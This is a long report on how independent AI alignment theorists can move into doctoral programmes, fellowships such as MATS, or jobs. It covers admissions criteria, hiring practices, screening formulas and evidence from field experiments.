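AFFINE's organisers expected even less immediate output from their seminar, for which they budgeted about $180,000. They thought it very likely that nobody would produce clearly promising research, because the problem was so hard and offered such poor feedback. They hoped instead to give newcomers a deep understanding of the problem. Thirty people attended the seminar, which ran from late April to late May 2026 at a chateau in the Czech countryside.

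The organisers had trouble persuading participants that nobody would judge them on output. In *AFFINE: A Retrospective* (2026), they write that participants kept trying to work out what the staff secretly wanted. One participant recalled a compulsory meeting halfway through at which the organisers told everyone to stop because they were focusing far too much on presentable results. The organisers say they finally got the message across by telling participants plainly that they were there for ambitious theory and should avoid anything they could make significant progress on within a month.

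The organisers wanted to judge the seminar by how freely participants learned to think, but admitted that they couldn't measure this. In the ratings they did collect, participants gave an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend the seminar and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. A month later, they were still in contact with an average of 7.3 other people from it. But Refine's participants were also enthusiastic, and none met the target, so high ratings don't show that anyone became a better researcher.

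Mayer had objected in advance that the proposal lacked an account of which skills make someone good at alignment research or how to teach them. Mateusz Bagiński, who created AFFINE, replied that the seminar was mainly for understanding the problem. Research skills would get more attention in a longer fellowship after it, though Bagiński didn't expect most people to acquire them even then. AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January, and its organisers plan to study Wentworth's MATS programme and MIRI's workshops for ideas.

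The organisers also argue that AI is making this kind of training more valuable. Models are already very good at coding and technical mathematics on well-specified problems, so the organisers expect progress to depend on people who can find the right questions. If they're right, a theorist's skill at framing problems will become more valuable, and some of their mathematical skill less so. But employers can check a calculation far more easily than they can judge the choice of a question.

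### Code, theorems and the hardest questions

Ngo's advice for beginners is almost the opposite of AFFINE's. Ngo says junior researchers should assume that conceptual research is useless until it "cashes out in writing code or proving theorems", and that they will have to do that part themselves. The main exception is threat modelling (working out how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe), though Ngo finds most of this work too vague to be useful. Senior researchers with intuitions from hands-on experience may be able to think mainly at a high level, but Ngo expects beginners who try this to drift away from useful work.

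Ngo still sees value in theory. *AGI safety career advice* recommends several mathematical research programmes and points out that nobody could have guessed how much biologists would learn from variation in finches' beaks. A theorist who proves theorems about idealised agents already meets Ngo's standard, while one who writes only informal essays does not. The standard also fits what Kahneman and Klein found about feedback, because a program that won't run or a gap in a proof reveals a mistake that could go unnoticed in an essay.

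TsviBT thinks this sort of discipline has serious drawbacks. In *Abstract advice*, TsviBT compares researchers who discuss only neat empirical or mathematical matters to people searching under a streetlight, because minds are too large and strange for those methods to capture what is important. AFFINE's organisers put much of the blame on funders and short programmes, because a newcomer who has to show results within months must accept somebody's framing of the problem before anyone knows whether it is right. Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), argues that newcomers themselves tend to move from hard problems to easy ones. AFFINE's experience partly supports Wentworth, because participants kept producing presentable work after the organisers had told them they didn't need to.

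Ngo and these critics could both be right, since Ngo is mostly concerned with how a beginner becomes useful and TsviBT with where the important problems are. Those may be the problems on which a beginner gets the least feedback. Ngo also mentored at AFFINE, so the two camps aren't entirely separate. But Ngo's advice has a clear advantage for a theorist's career, because following it produces work that a stranger can check.

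A reader of Wentworth's 2024 essay argued for patience because Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. Both had income that didn't depend on those results. Darwin had family money, and Einstein earned a salary at the Swiss patent office in the years just before he published the theory of relativity. TsviBT suggests balancing work on the hardest questions with work that others can evaluate more easily. For a theorist on short grants, that could be writing up a proof for a journal or replicating a machine-learning paper. Either would also reveal mistakes sooner.

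## Can a theorist without papers or a degree enter academia?

Many departments admit doctoral students who have published nothing, but few consider anyone without a first degree. Departments also want letters from academics who know the applicant's work, and a theorist who left university years ago may no longer know any.

### What an admissions committee reads

A doctoral application normally includes a transcript, three letters of recommendation, evidence of research ability and a statement of what the applicant wants to study. How much each counts depends on the field.

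Machine learning is the field where papers count most. In a guide to doctoral admissions, Dettmers (2018) ranked recommendations first and research experience, measured in publications, second. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) put the rough bar for the top 20 programmes at a first-author workshop paper and a leading-conference paper on which the applicant is about third author. Competition has probably grown since then. In *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), an interview study about posting papers before peer review, one computing researcher complained that even undergraduates now publish, which makes each paper less valuable. Papers also don't guarantee a place. An anonymous applicant in The GradCafe's *Carnegie Mellon University* listings reported being rejected from the machine learning doctorate in February 2025 despite two first-author papers and near-perfect grades.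 Another GradCafe applicant reported getting into the same department a year earlier with two conference papers, and thought that recommendation letters mattered most.

Computer science departments themselves put less stress on papers. The University of Oxford's DPhil in Computer Science doesn't require any for entry in 2026–27. MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department discourages applicants from sending journal articles because it receives so many applications, though they can include links. It wants letters about the applicant's ability to do independent research and gives no weight to character references.

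In mathematics, the University of Maryland lists the transcript, recommendation letters and the optional GRE subject test, a standardised exam, as the most important factors. Applicants may submit papers as a writing sample but don't have to. Rutgers' *Applications to Math PhD Program / Math Masters Program* says the subject test will be given "substantial weight", which helps self-taught theorists because they can earn a good score without anyone's recommendation. About half the exam is calculus, though, so someone who has learned only the mathematics needed for alignment questions would need to prepare.

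Mathematicians rely heavily on recommendation letters that compare the applicant with others. The University of Oklahoma's *Advice for letters of recommendation* asks writers to rank the applicant's mathematical ability against that of other students they have taught. Several professors interviewed for *Evaluating and Ranking Criteria for Mathematics Graduate Education Admissions* (2020) saw research experience without a letter from the supervisor as a major red flag, and one automatically disregarded such experience.

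Philosophy PhD admissions committees care most about the writing sample. The University of Chicago's *PhD Admissions Details* recommends about 20 pages and calls the sample the most important credential. UC San Diego gives similar advice. According to Leiter Reports' *Applying to PhD programs* (2021), only 5% to 8% of applicants to Rutgers had publications, and many of those were already in graduate programmes. Daily Nous' *Advice for Applying to PhD Programs in Philosophy* (2021) warns that a published paper is no "golden ticket", because committees judge the quality of the writing whether or not it has been published. Places are scarce, however, and Chicago makes 5 to 10 offers a year from a pool of 250 to 300 applicants.

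| What the committee reads | What it looks for | What a theorist can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | High grades in relevant courses | Old grades, recent courses, a good GRE mathematics score |
| Letters | Academics who can compare the applicant with other students | A former lecturer, an academic co-author or a master's supervisor |
| Research record | Papers, or a writing sample in philosophy | A proof or essay rewritten for outsiders |
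| Fit | Interests that match the department's | A proposal that builds on a possible supervisor's papers |

A professor's interest helps applicants more at some universities than at others. At Oxford, applicants who meet the academic criteria get an interview only if a supervisor is interested in their research. At MIT EECS, professors won't discuss supervision with anyone the department hasn't admitted, so a theorist can't start by persuading one.

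### Why forum posts rarely count

A committee usually sees a forum post as a line on a CV. Nobody has refereed the post, few academic papers cite it, and the committee has little time to judge its quality. *On the Use of Letters of Recommendation in Astronomy and Astrophysics* (2024) describes a similar problem in astronomy, where committees badly want direct evidence of research but applications rarely contain any except peer-reviewed papers.

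A committee member who does open the post may not understand it. Alignment researchers often write for people who have read a dozen earlier posts and know the vocabulary. Chicago advises against a writing sample on an "overly esoteric" topic, because philosophers from across the department have to understand it.

The people who best understand a theorist's work often can't write the recommendation letter a committee needs. A grant evaluator or fellow theorist may be able to explain why a result matters, but a mathematician who has taught hundreds of students can also say that the applicant is better than nearly all of them. Chicago finds letters from anyone other than professional philosophers of little help, and it cares more about how well the writer knows the applicant than about the writer's fame. A letter from an obscure logic lecturer who knows the applicant well would therefore probably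 help more than one from a famous alignment researcher.

Some academics also distrust the forums. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Krueger had earlier warned LessWrong readers that some established researchers thought the site's users were confident about things they knew little about. Krueger also collected the reasons safety researchers outside academia give for not publishing in ordinary machine learning venues. They say they already work with everyone they want to talk to, don't know how to write such papers, or are too busy. The first reason may suit someone with a secure job, but theorists who might need a stranger's approval in two years have a stronger case for publishing.

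Working on AI safety is less of a handicap now. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that it has become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. But this popularity also means that theorists compete with students who have published experiments.

Forum writing helps more with admission in philosophy than in other fields. A theorist can expand a good post into a 20-page essay and submit it as a writing sample without publishing it first. At Chicago, professors read some anonymized samples in the later rounds, but the department is unlikely to admit anyone whose grades or recommendation letters raise doubts.

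### Starting with no first degree

MIT's only institute-wide eligibility rule is a bachelor's degree or its equivalent, according to its *Procedures*. Some universities in Britain and Ireland make exceptions. The University of Leeds' *Exceptional cases for postgraduate research admission* lets a school argue for an applicant who doesn't meet the normal requirements, using evidence such as interview notes.

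University College Cork's *Policy on the Recognition of Prior Learning for Admission to Research Programmes* typically requires doctoral applicants without a degree to have ten years of relevant experience. They submit a portfolio and a proposal of 3,000 to 5,000 words, name two outside referees, and are interviewed by senior academics from other departments. They must also show "independently validated" research. A decade of well-regarded posts might meet the requirement for independent work, but a peer-reviewed paper would be much stronger evidence of quality. Cork may still start the applicant on a research master's.

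The University of Colorado Boulder's online master's in computer science is unusual in not requiring a bachelor's degree. It has no traditional application, and anyone who earns a B or better in each of three courses gets in. Coursera's *Online Degrees and Certificates* confirms that students' previous academic record doesn't matter. A doctoral programme may still require a bachelor's degree, so a theorist should ask the intended programmes before paying. Online students may also struggle to get to know a professor who could recommend them. An ordinary bachelor's degree takes longer but avoids both problems.

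### Starting with a first degree only

This theorist can apply to most American doctoral programs straight away, but Oxford requires either a strong four-year degree or a strong three-year degree plus a master's.

Recommendation letters will probably be the main difficulty. MIT EECS suggests that people who have been working for several years get at least one letter from a professor and the rest from employers. Oxford normally asks for two academic referees but accepts one from people who have been away from higher education for a long time. A theorist on individual grants may have no employer to ask, so the second and third letters would have to come from a fellowship mentor or a co-author. Chicago and Maryland invite applicants to explain long gaps in their studies, so a theorist can describe the grants and what came of them.

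A master's degree can provide recent grades, a thesis and a supervisor who has watched the theorist work. MIT EECS accepts a master's from elsewhere towards its doctoral requirements. Chicago considers a master's in philosophy neither an asset nor a liability, so it would help there mainly through the writing sample and letters it produces. Carnegie Mellon's philosophy department may suit agent foundations well because most of its students combine philosophy with mathematics or science. The department generally offers master's students a scholarship worth half their tuition, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Graduate Application Frequently Asked Questions*. Students must cover the other half and their living costs.

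A degree in the wrong subject doesn't necessarily rule out a PhD. NYU's *PhD in Data Science* accepts equivalent experience in place of courses in calculus, probability, statistics and programming.

### Starting with an unfinished doctorate

A theorist who has paused a doctorate, as Tsvi Benson-Tilsen did, has already passed the hardest selection stage. To return at MIT, a student needs written acknowledgement from the old department and a funding plan. Funding may be difficult to arrange if the former supervisor has retired, moved or spent the money on someone else.

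Someone who has left a PhD for good has to apply again and explain why this attempt will go better. MIT requires transcripts from every institution that gave the applicant a letter grade, so the applicant can't hide the earlier attempt. MIT EECS gives no credit for an unfinished degree elsewhere, while Stanford's *PhD Admissions Frequently Asked Questions* says that earlier units may count towards its residency requirement. The old supervisor's opinion matters more than the units. The mathematicians who distrusted research without a supervisor's letter compared the missing letter to a thesis adviser's refusal to recommend their own doctoral candidate. That letter is much easier to ask for before leaving than five years later.

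### From a forum post to a journal

One result in agent foundations took about nine years to get from LessWrong to a journal. It concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Vladimir Slepnev's LessWrong post *AI cooperation in practice* (2010) described computer programs that play this game by reading each other's code and looking for proofs about each other's behaviour before they choose a move.

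In the simplest version, a program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two such programs will cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. To see why, let P stand for "both programs cooperate". If a proof of P exists, each program will find it and cooperate, so □P → P. The programs' own logic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem, which also makes it hard for an agent to trust its successor, it can prove P.

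Six researchers, including Patrick LaVictoire and Paul Christiano, developed the idea in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) and presented a version at a workshop at AAAI, a major AI conference. Their proofs assumed programs with unlimited time to search. Andrew Critch, who already had a doctorate in mathematics, proved a form of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019. A logician could judge that theorem without caring about AI alignment. Slepnev is not an author of either paper, so a forum idea is more likely to help a theorist's application if the theorist also turns it into a paper.

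Caspar Oesterheld had no doctorate when *Theory and Decision*, a peer-reviewed journal, published *Robust Program Equilibrium* in 2019. While working for a small research nonprofit, Oesterheld had designed a program for the same game that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move. Oesterheld later began a doctorate in computer science under the game theorist Vincent Conitzer, first at Duke University and then at Carnegie Mellon. The paper may not have won Oesterheld the place, and Oesterheld already had a first degree, so the case offers little encouragement to someone without one.

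An academic co-author can help with the paper and write a recommendation letter. A philosophy journal rejected *Functional Decision Theory*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, neither of whom has a doctorate. Wolfgang Schwarz, one of the referees, later published his objections to explain why philosophers had been slow to take up the theory. Soares and Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher, defended the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which the *Journal of Philosophy* published in 2020. Levinstein's knowledge of what philosophers expect from an argument may have helped, though the two papers also differ in other ways.

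Journals and conferences can take months or years to decide, longer than many short grants last. Posting a preprint at the time of submission helps a little. One researcher interviewed for *Everyone Else Does It* found that preprints of papers still under review strengthened job applications.

### Is a doctorate worth the years?

The median doctorate at Maryland takes about five and a half years. At that pace, a theorist who started in autumn 2027 would finish in early 2033, and many people in the field expect advanced AI to arrive before then. According to *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a doctorate looks like a poor choice if human-level AI is five years away, but the time it takes is less of an issue if human-level AI is fifteen years away.

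A doctorate also draws people towards publishable questions, starting before they are admitted. The same guide tells would-be applicants in machine learning to choose a topic their supervisor finds interesting, to treat their own ideas as risky and not to worry about whether the project helps with alignment. One student in the seventh year of a doctorate, whose thesis had little to do with alignment, advised others to spend only the first couple of years preparing and the rest doing the work they had prepared for.

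Some universities, however, fund their students. Maryland covers tuition and typically pays $32,486 in each of the first two years and $27,486 a year after that, for 12 to 15 hours of teaching duties a week. This is less than half the annual rate of the invented theorist's $35,000 six-month grants and wouldn't quite cover living costs of $3,000 a month, but the theorist wouldn't have to reapply every six months. MIT EECS also funds its students throughout if they make satisfactory progress. Oxford applicants have to win a scholarship or find the money themselves.

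Transformer reports that the average computer science stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. A strong engineer who takes the stipend gives up that difference, but a theorist whom OpenAI wouldn't hire does not. For the theorist, even the pressure to publish may be useful, and they can use the degree in other jobs.

According to the 2022 guide, most of the disagreement about doctorates is over how well they train research taste. A theorist with a promising agenda and several years' funding has less to gain from that training than one who is struggling to get feedback. About a quarter of Maryland's doctoral students don't finish, but students who leave a doctorate early can sometimes get a master's degree instead. Michigan State University, for example, lets its philosophy students apply for one.

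## How do employers judge a theorist's record?

A theorist applying for a job has to convince different people than one applying for a doctorate. AI safety organisations know what agent foundations is, and someone there may have read the theorist's posts. A bank or an ordinary software company probably hasn't heard of either. Frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models, employ people who understand the theory but usually want them to write code as well.

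### A trusted colleague's word

In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, most of them from technical AI safety. They had plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality drops, and hiring the wrong person uses up supervision that organisations can't spare, so they look for people who can work independently and contribute straight away.

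Employers most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague whose standards they knew. They valued this above credentials, interviews and even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant.

Safety teams prefer a reference from a well-known alignment researcher to one from a professor, which may encourage theorists who have struggled to find academic referees. A recommendation from one of the few dozen people who know a theorist's name helps more with these teams than anywhere else.

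A forum reader can vouch for a theorist's writing and perhaps their taste, but a co-author has also seen how the theorist handles a failing experiment or a colleague who disagrees about the plan. Teichman's interviewees suggested that mentors write structured evaluations covering research taste, speed, communication and independence.

Admissions to MATS's own fellowship follow a similar pattern. MATS (2026) examined its application records in a set of 31 analyses, generated in May. They are unsigned and hosted on a separate site from MATS's own, but they use internal records such as mentors' ratings of fellows, so someone at MATS or working for it almost certainly produced them. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 cohort, and mentors ranked the ones they wanted. According to one of these analyses, *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants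 with a referee from an AI safety organisation, against 7.2% of those without one. For referees from academic machine learning, the figures were 11.3% and 7.1%.

Some of that gap must come from the applicants themselves, since people who know someone at a safety organisation have often done relevant work. There is little sign that these referees pick out better researchers. In the previous cohort, mentors gave fellows with such a referee an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the others. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that referee type did not help predict mentors' ratings once application reviewers' scores were taken into account. A good reference may therefore help a theorist get a place more than it helps predict their performance.

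BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI risk, heard much the same from more than ten hiring managers. They wanted people who cared about the risks and could take responsibility for a piece of work from start to finish, and they said a few impressive projects could substitute for years of experience. Long-term grantees have usually shown that they care and that they can keep working without a manager, but it is harder for them to show that they can finish something an employer needs. BlueDot and MATS both train people for these jobs, so they have an interest in concluding that training programmes help. MATS did, however, report the criticism that three months in a fellowship like its own is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well under close supervision.

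### Is a theorist a Connector?

In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), MATS introduced three labels for researchers. Connectors create research agendas, Iterators run experiments within them, and Amplifiers manage and communicate. At the time, few organisations showed much interest in Connectors. A small organisation typically grows around one Connector's idea and then needs people to test it. Many of the 31 people interviewed for the report wanted roughly 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

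Employers still preferred Iterators in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily running of experiments. Of the skills these organisations were short of, research taste was perhaps the most essential and among the hardest to teach.

This doesn't mean that conceptual theorists will be in demand, because MATS's Connectors are not usually pure theorists. The 2024 report names Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner as examples, and says that most Connectors have the technical knowledge to design and run experiments. They differ from Iterators in how they choose their experiments. Someone who has spent five years on Löb's theorem and never trained a model fits only part of that profile.

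The forecast is also uncertain. In 2024, interviewees made conflicting predictions about future needs. When a reader asked how well the earlier report had held up, Teichman replied that nobody had formally checked, and that the labs now seemed to want a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with extremely good taste. Even if the forecast is right, a theorist with five months of savings can't wait until late 2027, when the "within two years" it gives would end.

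However, interviews with existing employers may understate the demand for new ideas, because people with new agendas often start organisations instead of joining them. One reader of the 2024 report compared asking organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. In August 2026 MATS opened applications for a residency that gives researchers 6 to 24 months of support to pursue their own ambitious agendas. This is closer to an established theorist's work than most advertised jobs are.

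Demand for Amplifiers is also growing. Organisations approaching 20 staff told MATS in 2024 that they needed people to manage projects and researchers. A theorist who writes clearly has one of the skills the role requires, but one who has always worked alone has no record of management. Organisations can also often hire experienced managers from outside the field for this role.

### What job adverts ask for

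Job adverts show what employers say they want before they see any applicants. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 3,654 postings in AI safety and security, tagged by the main skills required. Research was the most common tag (43%), followed by policy (24.4%) and software engineering (20.7%). At AI labs, information security (48.7%) was more common than software engineering (39.2%) or research (37.1%).

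For a theorist, it matters more how often a research job also calls for software engineering. The last column below gives the share of research postings that were also tagged as software engineering.

| Employer | Postings | Tagged research | Research postings also tagged software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,654 | 43% | 23% |
| AI labs | 645 | 37.1% | 46% |
| UK AISI | 215 | 54.4% | 38% |
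| Nonprofits | 440 | 46.6% | 21% |
| Universities | 229 | 85.6% | 12% |

Nearly half of the labs' research jobs called for software engineering, compared with about a fifth of those at nonprofits. The remaining jobs don't necessarily suit theorists, because the research tag covers legal and policy research as well as technical work, and no tag separates mathematics or theory from running experiments. The tags also list only the most important skills, so a research job without the software tag may still involve a lot of programming.

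Many jobs, particularly senior ones, never reach the board, and some organisations fill posts without advertising. Some postings lead to several hires, and others repeat an earlier advert. The adverts also don't include the number of applicants. Since Teichman's interviewees relied heavily on people they knew, a theorist with good connections might do better than these figures suggest, and one without them might do worse.

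### Google DeepMind's interviews

Labs have two kinds of technical safety job. Researchers test new ideas, while implementation staff build the successful ones into products without making the models worse at anything else. According to MATS, implementation jobs require senior engineering skills that people usually develop over years in industry, and labs fill most of these jobs from their existing workforce. A theorist would have a better chance at a research job.

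In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) say that a researcher on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team has to be "a fairly skilled engineer". The team cares mainly about how productive an applicant is with strong coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs largely on their own. Applicants can use agents in every engineering interview, and the team expects most people who refuse to use them to fail. The interviews don't include memorised programming puzzles. A theorist therefore needs to be able to produce working software with an agent in an interview, but doesn't need to write good code by hand.

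Other parts of the guidance favour theorists. The team says conceptual arguments about future AI shape its work more than they do at most labs' safety teams, because it expects that much of the research on current systems won't carry over to the systems that pose the greatest risks. It looks for self-starters who can cope with uncertainty. It also finds motivation hard to judge from a CV, and asks applicants whose jobs don't show a concern with extreme risks to explain why they want to work on them. A theorist with several years of alignment grants would already have shown that concern.

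The fit is still imperfect. The team usually has in mind AI with roughly human-level raw intelligence, rather than the vastly more intelligent successors that agent foundations considers, and it expects to put more of its effort into implementing its research. Hiring takes at least a couple of months, longer than the invented theorist from the section on grants could wait at the end of the gap between grants.

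### A worked example of screening

MATS is one of the few places in the field where an outsider can see how a selector turned an applicant's record into a number. For the summer 2026 cohort, it used a language model to grade applicants' materials in the empirical track, which is for people who run experiments. It combined the grades into one score, and the top 600 or so went on to the mentors:

score = 0.50 × r × research + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills

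technical = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

The multiplier r depends on how closely an applicant's research experience matches the projects they want to join. It is 1.0 for a direct match, 0.85 for adjacent work and 0.60 for distant work.

An invented theorist scores 9 out of 10 for research, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 3 for software engineering, 9 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills. The theorist's technical mark is 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.20 × 9 = 3.7. An invented engineer scores 6 for research, 8 for both kinds of engineering, 5 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills. By the same formula, the engineer's technical mark is 7.4.

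| Applicant | Research after the multiplier | Technical | Soft skills | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist, direct match | 9.00 | 3.7 | 7 | 6.85 |
| Theorist, adjacent | 7.65 | 3.7 | 7 | 6.17 |
| Theorist, distant | 5.40 | 3.7 | 7 | 5.05 |
| Engineer, direct match | 6.00 | 7.4 | 7 | 6.64 |

The theorist outscores the engineer only if the grader accepts the theory as directly relevant. The engineer scores higher at any relevance multiplier below about 0.95, so "adjacent" work is not enough. But the theorist can gain more by making the work more relevant than by improving at engineering. Moving from distant to adjacent adds 1.13 to the score, while raising machine-learning engineering from 2 to 6 adds 0.70. A small experiment on the right subject might help with both.

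The marks out of ten are rescaled from MATS's real scores, which run from 0 to 4 (MATS, *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*). On the original scale, the theorist would get 2.74 with a direct match and 2.02 with a distant one, and the engineer would get 2.66.

MATS chose these weights by judgement. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* later calculated which weights would best have predicted whom the mentors ranked. Those weights were 0.57 for research, 0.23 for mathematics, 0.15 for software engineering, 0.05 for soft skills and zero for machine-learning engineering. With them, the invented theorist would score 8.02 for a direct match, far above the engineer's 6.11, and 5.96 for a distant match, slightly below the engineer.

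That would be a remarkable result for a programme that trains experimental researchers, but it is based on 480 applicants, of whom mentors ranked 65. Nearly all of them had reached that stage through a score that already included machine-learning engineering, so mentors saw few people who were very weak at it. The fitted weights also predicted mentors' choices only slightly better than the original formula. Given one applicant whom a mentor ranked and one whom nobody ranked, the original formula scored the ranked applicant higher 67% of the time and the fitted weights did so 71% of the time, with overlapping margins of error.

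Mentors in different areas also look for different skills. In MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, mathematics was the strongest predictor of who got ranked by mentors in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, but it made little difference to mentors who test models for dangerous capabilities. Mentors in AI control and oversight, which means keeping models in check even if they have the wrong goals, put more weight on software engineering and soft skills. A mathematically strong theorist who wants to move into experimental work therefore seems to have the best chance in interpretability.

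### The theory track

Few pure theorists need to go through that formula, because MATS has a separate track for theory. MATS wants applicants to this track to work independently, reason formally with ease and write clearly about abstract ideas. Their background matters less than evidence that they can do hard formal work, preferably in writing that mentors can read. An agent foundations post that a doctoral committee would skip could therefore be the strongest part of a MATS application.

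Individual mentors' requirements vary a lot. Abram Demski describes fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. Someone excellent at one with almost none of the other could still be an acceptable fit, but the philosopher would probably struggle to produce or check proofs, and the mathematician might struggle to tell which theorems are useful. The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical research group in Berkeley, wants a strong mathematical background. One mentor who studies how agents model, merge with and threaten each other requires no qualifications. Another pair, who work on how neural networks represent the world, want substantial research or engineering experience.

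Getting into MATS is no easier for theory applicants than for empirical ones. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 687 people chose the theory track for summer 2026 and 36 of them (5.2%) got offers, compared with 107 of 1,683 (6.4%) for the empirical track. Applicants could choose several tracks, and at least 17 of the 36 had also chosen the empirical one, so at most 19 offers went to people who chose theory without it.

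MATS has since changed its process. For the cohort starting in January 2027, it gave empirical applicants one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill, with a coding test of three to five hours. Theory applicants applied directly to individual mentors, who can still set their own tests. Applications for the following summer open on 17 December.

MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that the number of years an applicant had spent on AI safety only weakly predicted whether a mentor ranked them. Someone with ten years of grants may have made steady progress or drifted after one good year, and it is hard to tell which from an application form. MATS advises applicants to build visible evidence of their skills, such as publications, blog posts and open-source projects.

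### How much a rejection means

Selectors who see only an application are not very good at predicting who will do well. Mentors rate MATS fellows during the programme, and MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* finds that application information accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the differences in ratings across three cohorts. Other factors probably included the choice of project and how well the fellow got on with the mentor.

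In the same three cohorts, applicants who scored higher on a standard coding test were more likely to get in, but MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found almost no relation between the scores and mentors' later ratings (the correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02). These figures include only people whom MATS admitted, most of whom could presumably code reasonably well, so they don't show that someone who can't program at all would have coped. But they do suggest that above some level, extra coding speed helps an applicant get in more than it helps with the research.

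In summer 2026, MATS also tested research taste directly by having 393 applicants to the empirical track evaluate a hypothetical research direction in writing. *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that their results had almost no correlation (0.03) with the score from their CVs and other materials, but predicted mentors' choices about as well as that score did. Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants who exceeded expectations on the test and 12% of those who fell below them. A theorist with a thin CV may therefore do much better on a test like this than in a CV review.

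None of these numbers come from theorists as a group, but a theorist rejected by MATS learns little about their ability to do the work. MATS doesn't hold earlier rejections against applicants and regularly accepts people who have applied many times. An employer with one vacancy is less likely to consider someone a fourth time.

### Employers outside AI safety

Most employers have no reason to care about alignment. The best evidence on how they might treat a theorist comes from field experiments in which economists send invented applications to real employers and count the replies. None of these experiments involved alignment theorists, so they apply only by analogy.

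The first analogy is with unemployment. In *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo sent fictitious résumés to job postings in 100 American cities. According to J-PAL's *Dependence Duration and Labor Market Conditions*, they sent 12,054 résumés to 3,040 openings. The longer an applicant had been out of work, the less likely employers were to call back, and most of the drop came in the first eight months.

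Theorists on grants are working, so the comparison with unemployed applicants holds only where a recruiter doesn't recognise the work. To someone who has never heard of the LTFF, "independent researcher" may look like unemployment. Two six-month grants with a gap between them would then look like well over eight months without a job. The decline was also steeper in cities with plenty of jobs, perhaps because employers there assumed that anyone good would already have found one. An unexplained year may do less harm when jobs are scarce.

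Company founders are a closer comparison, because they too have chosen their own work and had no manager. In *The Evaluation of Founder Failure and Success by Hiring Firms*, Botelho and Chang (2023) sent 2,400 applications for entry-level software engineering jobs in six American metropolitan areas, randomly varying whether the applicant had founded a company. Employers called back about 24% of non-founders and about 14% of founders.

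Successful founders did worst. They got 33% fewer callbacks than founders whose companies had failed, according to an abstract for the China Innovation Entrepreneurship Seminar (2022), where Botelho presented the research. The abstract attributes this difference to older firms. If employers had simply doubted founders' ability, success should have helped. Botelho and Chang concluded that employers worried more about whether a former founder would fit in and stay.

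An ordinary employer might also worry that a theorist would leave. Someone who has lived on modest grants for six years to work on what they consider the world's most important problem may well quit as soon as another grant arrives. A more distinguished record in theory could even make that worry worse. But Botelho and Chang compared founders with similarly qualified applicants, and a recruiter may reject a theorist who has no degree or engineering experience before considering whether they would stay.

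The Strategic Management Society's *why big businesses struggle to hire entrepreneurs* describes research in which recruiters who hoped to start a business penalised former entrepreneurs less. The study found no difference between successful and unsuccessful founders, so the extra penalty for success is less certain than the penalty for having been a founder. If the pattern carries over to theorists, they should have better luck with people who have had unusual careers themselves, and younger firms may have more of them.

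### Can AI supply the missing skills?

AI systems can now do much of what a theorist never learned to do, including writing working software from a description and proving theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. A theorist might reasonably ask whether a lack of engineering skills still matters.

Teichman's interviewees thought senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones, because they noticed when generated code was badly designed and told the tool how to fix it. Juniors often accepted whatever the tool produced and ended up with tangled code that someone later had to rewrite. A theorist who has never maintained a large program would probably make the same mistakes as the juniors.

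This impression comes from a small group of interviews a year ago, and coding agents have improved since. It also applies more to software that a company will maintain for years than to an experiment that a researcher abandons after a month. Google DeepMind's decision to allow agents in its interviews suggests that at least one major employer now cares about the result, not how the applicant learned to produce it. A theorist who can specify an experiment precisely and spot an absurd result has some of the necessary skills. Others, such as recognizing that a training run has failed for a mundane reason, usually come from having done many runs.

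AI theorem proving competes with something theorists are good at. An employer has less reason to pay for a person who can prove a lemma in a month if a model can do it overnight. Proof-checking software helps self-taught mathematicians show that a result is correct without a professor to vouch for them. But a checked proof is weaker evidence of ability than it once would have been, because a stranger can no longer assume that the person who submitted it found it.

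That leaves judgement about which questions are worth asking, which Teichman's interviewees and AFFINE's organisers expected to matter more as AI takes over the execution. But theorists can't assume that years of conceptual work have given them this judgement, and employers have even less evidence of it.

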